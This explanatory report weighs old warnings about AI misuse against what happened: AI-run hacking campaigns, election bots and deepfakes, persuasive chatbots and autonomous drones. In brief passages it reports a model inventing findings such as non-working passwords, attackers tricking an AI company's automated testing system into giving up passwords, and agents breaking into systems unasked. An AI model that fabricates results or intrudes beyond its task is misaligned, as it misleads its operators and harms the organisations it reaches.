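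Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on part of an intrusion. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise two or three dozen jobs at once.

However, the model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate of 80 to 90% comes from the company's own analysis of the volume and pattern of requests. The company did not name any victims or publish technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account.

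### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table shows four of its hacking cases.

| Attackers | Targets | AI's part | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | More than 20 organisations, mainly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Work at every stage, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen files | Hundreds of gigabytes of data; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
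| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Technology providers, an airline, an energy company and others | "Nearly all of the work" in one series of thefts | Over a terabyte from one provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Unattended searches for software flaws and targets; people joined in for break-ins | Students' personal data; citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency |
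| One French-speaking political activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Reconnaissance and help with writing attack code | About 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and says they are not typical misuse. The company has an interest in making them look impressive, since they advertise both its vigilance and the power of its models. But it also has some reason to understate the harm, because it is admitting that its own product helped steal the data.

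*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Anthropic's model to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which suggests most attackers wanted help with preparation rather than the break-in itself.

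The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They designed the risk score themselves. It adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so an account can score highly even if no one was harmed. They included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail.

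Other companies reported similar growth. The security firm CrowdStrike counted almost twice as many AI-enabled attacks as a year earlier (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, and victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the trend is more believable than the exact figure.

On 24 November the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, one freely available attack program had reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the program.

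Two days later the head of Switzerland's cybersecurity agency announced the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents. Four had succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, which includes services such as electricity and drinking water. The attacks caused no major disruption, and nobody has identified the attackers. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) also describes an Italian government bulletin about agents that broke into many systems within a few hours.

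Severe damage to infrastructure was still a forecast. Earlier that month, *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the British agency's view that AI malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. The Swiss cases show that attackers using AI can get into infrastructure organisations, but do not yet show that they can shut anything down.

### Old attacks, only faster?

The NCSC thinks AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. It found that none of the weaknesses in the recent incidents was new, and that the agents used tools ordinary attackers could already get. Martin reports that the agency believes standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect. The Chinese espionage campaign fits this view, since its operators relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security software.

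Some of the cases from 2026 don't fit. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this was the first confirmed case, and the criminals planned to use the attack on a large scale. The Chinese-speaking group in the table found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. If those findings are real, AI is helping attackers find new weaknesses as well as exploit known ones faster.

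Some headlines made the Google case sound more dramatic than it was. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* said that the company had stopped the attack before it started. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE added that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them.

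A second reply is that AI has changed who can attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how government hackers have lost the skill advantage they used to have over lone criminals. The best example is the French-speaking activist who, working alone, attacked parties, newsrooms and their suppliers. Anthropic believes such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the activist was a capable programmer who had built some of his own tools.

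Speed can also decide whether a defence works. The Russian-speaking spies had agents that checked whether security products detected their malware and rebuilt it if so. Defenders used to gain time by updating their products to detect new malware, but automatic rebuilding takes away much of that time. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An attack that fast could happen overnight while the company's security staff were asleep.

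The NCSC is probably right about the methods in most attacks. But an old method can do much more harm when one person uses it on dozens of organisations at once. Nobody has measured that extra harm across all attacks. Defenders use AI too, as the US Government Accountability Office stressed in a November report covered by EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026). Attackers seem to be gaining more for now. One of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects that to continue in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

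### Verdicts and lags

Horvitz and Selman's malware warning is a hit. They named people, organisations and hostile governments as potential users, and criminals, an activist and state hackers have since used AI that can reason about a network and attack it. Such cases have recurred, and there is good evidence that AI added to the harm, though most of it comes from one company. The first case came just under 16 years after the warning, whether one counts LameHug or the extortion campaign. No agency publishes a comparable count, so it is not known when, or whether, cases reached thousands a year. The same passage also earned a partial hit for its prediction about personal data, so the two results should not count as independent successes.

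Seymour and Tully's demonstration, which they published to warn people of the danger, is also a hit. They showed software choosing targets and writing to them, and the Russian-speaking spies got AI to research, send and monitor phishing emails. The first case came seven and a half years after the demonstration if the requests for phishing text disclosed in February 2024 count, and nine to ten years after it if AI must do most of the work. Thousands of cases a year seem likely by now because the messages are so cheap to produce, but nobody has documented them separately.

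Pistono and Yampolskiy's list is too vague to score or to be given a lag. It included almost every possible culprit, so it was almost certain to include the right one. It was also about people who build a malicious AI, whereas most of the hackers on record misused ordinary commercial models. Their remark about open-source AI has proved more accurate. The NCSC attributes the recent rise partly to free attack programs combined with cheap, capable open models.

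Dietterich and Horvitz get no verdict or lag for misuse, because they were warning about attacks on AI systems. They were right that AI would give attackers new ways in. In 2026 a Russian-speaking group tricked one AI company's automated testing system into handing over its passwords, then tried similar methods on about 30 others in four days. (AI agents have also broken into systems unasked, but that is not misuse either.)

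## Did bots and faked media distort elections?

Political operatives and governments have repeatedly used automated accounts and AI-made recordings in election campaigns, but nobody has shown that these changed who won. The early warnings were mainly about social bots, which are software-run accounts that pose as ordinary people. For years, researchers were too confident that they could count these bots.

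### Warnings about bots and impostors

*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014), by five computer scientists at Indiana University, warned that bots could inflate support for a candidate and so influence an election. Bots had already promoted some candidates and smeared others during the 2010 US midterms, with thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites. Ferrara and colleagues pointed out that false stories were an old problem, but they worried that bots could make any story, true or false, look as if many people believed it. They admitted that nobody knew how many bots there were.

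Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted a law against machines that pass for people. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) based the idea on an 1865 British law that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. Walsh applied the rule to self-driving cars, phone assistants, online poker and computer-written news, but did not mention elections. He did ask what would happen if an AI impersonated someone we trust, and suggested that it might trick us into obeying it.

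In a short paragraph in September 2016, the AI100 panel said that political actors were already using AI to draw electoral districts in their own favour, to target robocalls (automated telephone calls) "designed to suppress votes", and to run bots on social media. The paragraph made no prediction, and its only reference was the website of a research project on political bots. About the robocalls, the panel seems to have meant that AI helped to choose whom to call, since it did not mention fake voices.

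### Counting bots in 2016

The best-known count of election bots appeared in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election. In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) collected 20.7 million election tweets from about 2.8 million accounts. They estimated that 400,000 of the accounts, or 15%, were bots, and that these bots wrote about a fifth of the tweets.

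They used a program called BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which some of the Indiana researchers had built. It learned from about 15,000 accounts labelled as bots and 15,000 labelled as human. Many of the bots had been caught by a Texas team, which in 2011 created accounts that posted gibberish no person would want to read and then looked at who followed them.

For each account, the program calculates more than 1,000 features, such as how often the account posts, what share of its posts are retweets, how old it is, whether it still has the default profile, and whether its name looks random. It compares these with the examples it was trained on and gives the account a score between 0 and 1. Bessi and Ferrara counted any account that scored above 0.5 as a bot.

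Because Twitter limited data requests, Bessi and Ferrara could test only the 50,000 most active accounts. Their bot-detection program classed 7,183 as bots and 40,163 as human, and could not classify the rest. Bots made up 15% of the classified accounts, and Bessi and Ferrara estimated the same share for all 2.8 million accounts. That estimate assumes bots were as common among accounts that tweeted once or twice as among the most active ones, which is doubtful because many bots are built to post constantly.

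According to Motherboard, a team at Oxford University got even higher figures, attributing to bots a third of pro-Trump tweets and a fifth of pro-Clinton tweets between the first two debates. The team treated accounts that posted on the subject at least 50 times a day as automated, a rule that also counts very active people as bots.

### People mistaken for bots

Botometer's makers reported an accuracy of about 95%, but this was an AUC, the probability that the tool would rate a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen person. An AUC doesn't measure what share of flagged accounts are bots, so many of the accounts Botometer flagged could still be people.

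Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the program daily for three months on 4,134 accounts already labelled as human or automated. They then worked out how it would perform if 15% of all accounts were bots. In a group of 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, the program with a strict cut-off of 0.76 would flag about 51 accounts, of which 30 would be bots and 21 would be people. It would miss the other 120 bots. A lower cut-off would catch more bots but also flag more people.

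The results were worse for German accounts, and they weren't stable. More than a quarter of the newer bots in the test crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once during the three months, so a researcher could have counted the same account as a bot or a person on different days.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, made the strongest case against studies that rely on Botometer. When they ran it on members of the US Congress in April 2018, it classed 47% of them as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because someone had added those politicians to the training examples. They also repeated a study that had found that 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers were bots in 2017. In 2019 they got 52% with the same cut-off and 67% with the more usual cut-off of 0.5.

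They then checked flagged accounts by hand. None of the 109 they picked from the German followers was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to produce a high score. In a second study, of tweets about vaccines, they examined 121 flagged accounts and found 116 people and five harmless automated feeds. The people included a trauma surgeon and several paediatricians.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays and Schutzman, 2023) helps explain how such a program could do so well in its makers' tests. The paper found that very simple rules, based on a handful of features, scored almost as well as sophisticated tools on most of the standard test sets. The rules worked because of quirks in how researchers had collected each set, and they did not work on new accounts.

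No one in this group rechecked the accounts from 2016, so Bessi and Ferrara's 15% estimate is unsupported rather than disproved. But the criticism is strong enough that the estimate shouldn't be used as evidence that bots were common.

### Bots that were real

Gallwitz and Kreil went further and wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. That claim is too strong, because they could examine only accounts that were still online, and Twitter had already removed many of the suspicious ones.

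Twitter had technical data that outside researchers lacked. In January 2018 it said it had found 50,258 automated accounts with links to Russia that had tweeted about the 2016 election. That was about 0.016% of all its accounts, far below the one-in-seven figure. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter). It said a Russian operation had created them with AI-assisted software to pose as Americans.

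Language models have also made bots better at conversation. In 2023 Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote the 2014 warning, and Kai-Cheng Yang described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. The network promoted cryptocurrency websites rather than candidates, and they found it because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's refusals to answer.

The best evidence on whether such accounts influenced voters is a 2023 study in Nature Communications by Gregory Eady and colleagues. They compared survey answers that about 1,500 Americans gave before and after the 2016 election with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. Only 1% of the users, mostly committed Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian influence accounts, many of which were run by people. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or voting.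 The study covers only Twitter, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice described Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told people to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting then.

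The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, shows how little the operation required. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8:57 one Saturday morning. The magician made the recording with commercial voice-cloning software and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. On Sunday evening a telemarketing company placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12. Kramer had told the company to display the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. He had found the number in a public filing.

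AI made the voice but did not help choose the targets. Kramer supplied a list of people who had voted in an earlier Democratic primary.

The calls did not change the result. Biden was not on the ballot but won on write-ins by more than 50,000 votes. He would have won easily even if every call had kept one of his supporters at home. Kramer cited Biden's wide win when he disputed that the calls had reduced turnout, according to Fortune (2024).

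The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false phone number, which would have been an offence even if a human mimic had recorded the message. According to CyberScoop, the fine was $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls, doubled because the conduct was so serious. CyberScoop also reports that Kramer was then a paid consultant to Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Phillips's campaign denied any part in the calls. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

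In June 2025 a state jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges. He testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was an unofficial straw poll (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He said he would not pay the fine. In a separate civil case, a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court (2025) recommended a judgment against him that October. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that the court had ordered him to pay $7,500 to each voter who had sued and had banned him from making such calls nationwide, but he planned to defy that order too.

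Walsh's law would probably not have stopped Kramer, who was already breaking the rule on caller identification. Versions of the law now exist. Gallwitz and Kreil mention California's 2019 bot disclosure rule and a German one from 2020, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. These laws are more useful against companies, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect, than against people trying to deceive.

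### The elections of 2024 and after

Many people expected much worse in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections. In Nieman Lab's predictions for that year, Matt Skibinski of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote that he had made a fake Biden robocall in under five minutes, for free. He forecast that AI would let anyone produce misinformation in 2024. He was right that it was easy, and the New Hampshire robocalls came within weeks.

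The predicted flood of AI fakes did not arrive in the 2024 elections. *The Apocalypse That Wasn't*, a December 2024 review by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, found that campaigns used AI widely, but often for ordinary work such as translating speeches and drafting messages. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the main elections. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only a small part of what circulates. But the Alan Turing Institute in London, which does not share that interest, found only 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election, and no evidence that AI had measurably changed any result it examined.

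Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 political uses of AI in a database compiled by the magazine Wired. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the rest, they argued that a video editor or an actor could usually have produced something just as misleading without AI.

People who argue that faked media has distorted elections most often cite Slovakia. Two days before its election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, but no study has separated the recording's effect from other influences on the vote, such as years of pro-Russian propaganda and widespread distrust of institutions. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she still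 won by a landslide.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is harder to classify. The constitutional court annulled the first round in December, after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The court cited the improper use of digital technology and AI, along with undeclared funding. Online manipulation did lead to a different result, but only because judges intervened. The published evidence does not show how many votes the campaign won or what AI contributed to it.

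It is too early to judge the US midterms of November 2026; Eady and colleagues published their results more than six years after the election they studied. American parties were willing to use the technology. In October 2025 the committee that works to elect Republican senators released an AI-made video, with a small AI label, of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying on camera what he had only said to a newspaper. Most of the early warnings were about anonymous culprits, not a party committee publishing under its own name.

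### Chatbots that argue

A bot that retweets slogans cannot answer objections. A language model can, and by 2025 there was good experimental evidence that this changes minds.

| Experiment, published 2025 | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Given basic personal details, GPT-4 beat human debaters in 64% of the debates where one side was more persuasive |
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 | A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale; a pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 |
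| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | Opposing voters moved about 10 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | 76,977 | Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27% |

Although the American effect sounds small, Hause Lin and colleagues estimate that it was roughly four times that of political advertisements in earlier presidential races. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped only a little. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found otherwise, but Hackenburg's British study was about 85 times larger. The small benefit from tailoring suggests that the kind of profiling Cambridge Analytica sold is less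 important than people feared.

All of these participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine, whereas most voters would leave the chat. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tried to allow for this in a 2025 study with 10,417 participants. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning, but that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand. The experiments therefore show that chatbots can persuade voters, but there is no known case of this deciding an election. This could change quickly if people start asking their everyday chatbot how to vote, because nobody would then have to recruit the audience.

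### Calling a real recording fake

Fakes can also help a politician who has been caught on tape, because the claim that a genuine recording is fake becomes more believable as people learn about deepfakes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2018, but a reader of an academic blog had noticed the problem in 2016, in the discussion of Face2Face.

Politicians have tried to dismiss real evidence as fake. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two recordings in which he seemed to accuse his own party of corruption were fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged that one was authentic and could not determine whether the other was. He still lost the finance ministry within weeks. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of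 a Kamala Harris rally, which thousands of people had attended and several news organisations had filmed.

It is less clear whether politicians gain support by dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who learned of a real scandal and then read the politician's response. Claiming misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video was easy to make, so voters may since have become more willing to doubt what they see.

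### Used, common or decisive?

The warnings about elections combine several claims, and they do not all get the same score.

| Claim | Verdict | Lag to first case | Lag to thousands of cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use bots to sway elections (Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) | Hit | None, since use came first | Just over 2 years |
| Bots will be common (same paper) | Partial hit | None, since use came first | Just over 2 years |
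| Bots will change results (same paper) | Miss | No value | No value |
| AI will impersonate someone we trust (Walsh, 2015) | Partial hit | About 3½ years, or just over 8 | Not established |

The hit took little foresight, because Ferrara and colleagues were partly describing what had happened in 2010. The two-year lag is based on counting each automated account that Twitter identified in 2016 as a case of AI misuse, but many of those bots needed only a simple script, and nobody has measured how much AI added. The second claim is only a partial hit because the same paper imagined people moving through "a world populated mostly by bots". Thousands of political bots existed, but reliable counts put them far short of a majority.

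The miss is the least certain of these verdicts. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 US election, and no existing study could detect an effect that small. But after ten years of studies, researchers have not shown that bots or faked media changed the result of any election, and they would probably have detected a large effect.

Walsh's warning is a partial hit because he imagined an AI tricking people, whereas in the known cases a person used AI to trick them. The shorter lag runs from his warning to the 2019 theft from a British energy firm, and the longer one runs to the New Hampshire calls. The AI100 passage contains no prediction, so it has no verdict or lag. No qualifying warning from the period named faked recordings of politicians as a threat to elections. People have used such recordings in many countries since 2023, without any measured effect on who won.

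## Did autonomous weapons spread to armies and terrorists?

Several armies now have weapons that can find and attack a target without a human decision. Armies have probably used them in Ukraine and possibly in Libya, but such attacks still seem uncommon. In most AI-guided strikes, a person picks the target and software steers the drone towards it. Terrorists and other armed groups also use drones, but in their best-known attacks they flew the drones by hand or sent them to fixed coordinates.

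### Robots to replace the suicide bomber

Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, addressed a military think tank in London on 27 February 2008. According to his university's press release, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), he saw the first steps towards an international robot arms race and thought robots might soon replace the suicide bomber as a standard terrorist weapon. At the time, more than 4,000 military robots were on the ground in Iraq, and humans still made every decision to kill.

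Sharkey argued that once armies had robot weapons, other people could copy them fairly easily, because prices were falling and amateurs could buy ready-made parts. He would not explain how to build one, but he said a small drone with satellite navigation and an autopilot would cost about £250.

He gave no date, but Reuters' *Killer robots pose threat* (2008) reported that he believed robots would "soon" be a realistic option for extremists. The Register's *AI prof* (2008) dismissed the speech as "another robopocalypse warning".

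The AAAI panel discussed autonomous weapons a year later. According to The New York Times, its members agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. On a loose definition, they had existed for decades. In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a flying bomb that attacks air-defence radars. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any radar it detects, without a person choosing which one.

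### Six claims in one letter

The open letter that researchers signed in July 2015 described more capable weapons. The text on the Future of Life Institute's website gives the example of an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met "certain pre-defined criteria". The letter's definition requires a weapon to select its own target, so it excludes a drone if a pilot picks out a tank and software handles the last few hundred metres.

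The letter contains six claims that need separate scores:

1. Armies could deploy such weapons within years.
2. If any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons would become cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce.
4. They would appear on the black market.
5. Terrorists would get them.
6. Dictators would use them to control their populations, and warlords would use them for ethnic cleansing.

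The signatories expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because an armed quadcopter, unlike a nuclear weapon, does not require expensive, hard-to-obtain materials. They stated the last three claims without conditions, as "only a matter of time".

### What happened in Libya?

In spring 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones had "hunted down" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. Some of the drones were remotely piloted, and others were what the panel called lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

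The UN experts wrote that piloted drones "or" autonomous ones had attacked the convoys. They described how the weapons had been programmed but did not describe any particular strike. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the experts did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Headlines were less cautious when journalists noticed the passage in 2021, suggesting that killer robots had hunted people for the first time.

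Some of the coverage also contained a mistake. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints an article from The Verge that describes Haftar's forces as suffering "significant casualties". In the UN experts' report, that phrase refers to the forces' Russian-made air-defence systems. The date of the reported attack is also approximate. The government's offensive began on 27 March 2020, but the experts list 27 May as the day they identified the delivery of Kargu-2 drones from Turkey.

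The Turkish side denied the story. Özgür Güleryüz, head of the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, said that a human operator presses a button, according to EurAsian Times. The official İsmail Demir insisted that Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an interest in denying the story. But the company had advertised that the drone could use machine learning against stationary or moving targets, giving "vehicle, person etc." as examples.

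Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone researcher, thought the UN report "heavily implies" that the drones attacked autonomously. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said we don't know whether it did. He also pointed out that the government had used howitzers and long-range missiles in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's position fits the evidence better, because the UN experts published no recording, control software or operator's account.

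Better evidence may never appear because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 that chooses its own target looks exactly like one flown by a remote pilot. The difference is in the software settings, and the explosion destroys the drone that stored them.

### How drones guide themselves in Ukraine

A pilot normally flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link, and so can the ground when the drone drops low for its final approach. The pilot then loses control just before impact.

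Terminal guidance solves this problem. While the link works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The drone's computer stores that part of the picture and searches for a match in each new frame. If the vehicle has moved to the left of the picture, the computer steers left until the vehicle is back in the centre. The computer keeps doing this after the link fails, so the drone still hits the vehicle the pilot chose.

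Autonomous navigation seems to help drones reach their targets far more often. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that it raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This was not a controlled comparison, and conditions vary widely along the front. If the figures are roughly right, an army that needed 100 drones to make 15 hits could now do so with about 20.

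Such drones are outside the letter's definition because a person selects the target. The next step is software that finds targets itself. In Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *Found – hit. Already without an operator* (2026), an enthusiastic user tells Radio Svoboda that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all, and marks it with a square. If the pilot must approve the target, a person still makes the decision. Changing a setting may be enough to let the drone attack without approval, which would make it an autonomous weapon in the letter's sense.

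Some Ukrainian drones have probably made that change. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Saker Scout, a drone whose software could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, had carried out small-scale attacks without human control. The information came from the drone's maker, which had a product to sell. But the maker was describing its own weapon in a war it openly supported, whereas the Turkish company was answering an accusation.

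Accounts from 2026 differ on how far autonomous weapons had spread. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls them a "battlefield reality" in Ukraine, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of their deployment. The Ukrainian news agency UNN is more cautious, reporting in *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, writes that both sides use AI-powered drones. She also reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year, which suggests he did not think it was doing so yet.

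Activists who want autonomous weapons banned told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is the most useful statement on scale because campaigners have an incentive to describe the problem as large.

### A race, and cheap drones by the million

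Governments have raced to develop these weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Russia and Ukraine have competed more directly, since each new jammer gives the other side a reason to make its drones less dependent on radio.

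Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded a military start-up, Perennial Autonomy, which has become one of the main suppliers of AI drones on the Ukrainian side, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). The signatories of the 2015 open letter had written that most AI researchers had "no interest in building AI weapons". That may still be true, but the companies needed only a few researchers to build them.

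The claim about cheap mass production is half right. Ukraine's defence ministry said it had bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024, at a typical price of a few hundred dollars each. Pilots flew nearly all of them. In 2025 an American-German company, Auterion, won a Pentagon contract of about $50 million to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 per drone. The kits let a drone follow a moving target after its pilot has locked onto it. Drones that steer themselves are now in mass production, but there is no comparable evidence that drones that choose their own targets are.

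### What armed groups have used

Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, with pilots aiming through the cameras. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. The Russian defence ministry said they had flown by satellite navigation to coordinates entered beforehand. The drones closely resembled the machine Sharkey had priced at £250 almost ten years earlier.

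A drone of that kind flies to set coordinates and explodes there, whatever is at that spot, so it doesn't select its own target. Armed groups in Colombia and Mexico have also attacked with drones, usually commercial models flown by a pilot. Sharkey was right that cheap parts would let terrorists obtain flying weapons, but these have added to the threat from suicide bombers rather than replacing it, and bombers have continued to kill people in Pakistan and elsewhere.

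Armed groups have had little reason to pay for autonomy. Armies need it mainly because their enemies jam their radio links, but armed groups' targets, such as markets and police stations, don't move and seldom have jammers. This could change if police forces install more jammers, and the guidance kits now in Ukraine would be easy to smuggle. The black market also matters less than the signatories expected, because anyone can legally buy an ordinary drone and fix explosives to it.

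Armed forces have used drones in atrocities, but that doesn't show that software picked the victims, as the letter's warning about dictators and ethnic cleansing would require. In Sudan, for example, the Rapid Support Forces, which the US government accused of genocide in January 2025, have attacked civilians in Darfur with drones. After the UN talks in November 2026, Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that autonomous weapons "enable atrocities", but he named no case in the statement as ABC News quotes it. The closest match to the letter's warning is the police system in Xinjiang that flagged people for detention, though it involved no autonomous weapon.

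### When a person approves the machine's choice

The letter's definition leaves out AI that suggests targets for a person to approve, which has become common in wealthy armies. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to search drone video for people and vehicles using software. Google worked on it until thousands of its employees protested in 2018. The later version, which Palantir built, combines images and other intelligence on one screen and marks possible targets. An officer accepts or rejects each one, and the system helps assign a weapon. An American official told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on a single day that February.

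None of this involves an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. But approval can mean very little if the list of targets is long. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied an American army corps that used Maven and reported that about 20 people could handle targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 cited anonymous intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

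If the officers' account is accurate, the ban proposed in the 2015 letter would have permitted the system. The signatories asked for "meaningful human control", and how much such a ban would restrict depends on what counts as "meaningful". A tired officer pressing a button could easily satisfy a rule that required only a human decision.

### The objections of 2015

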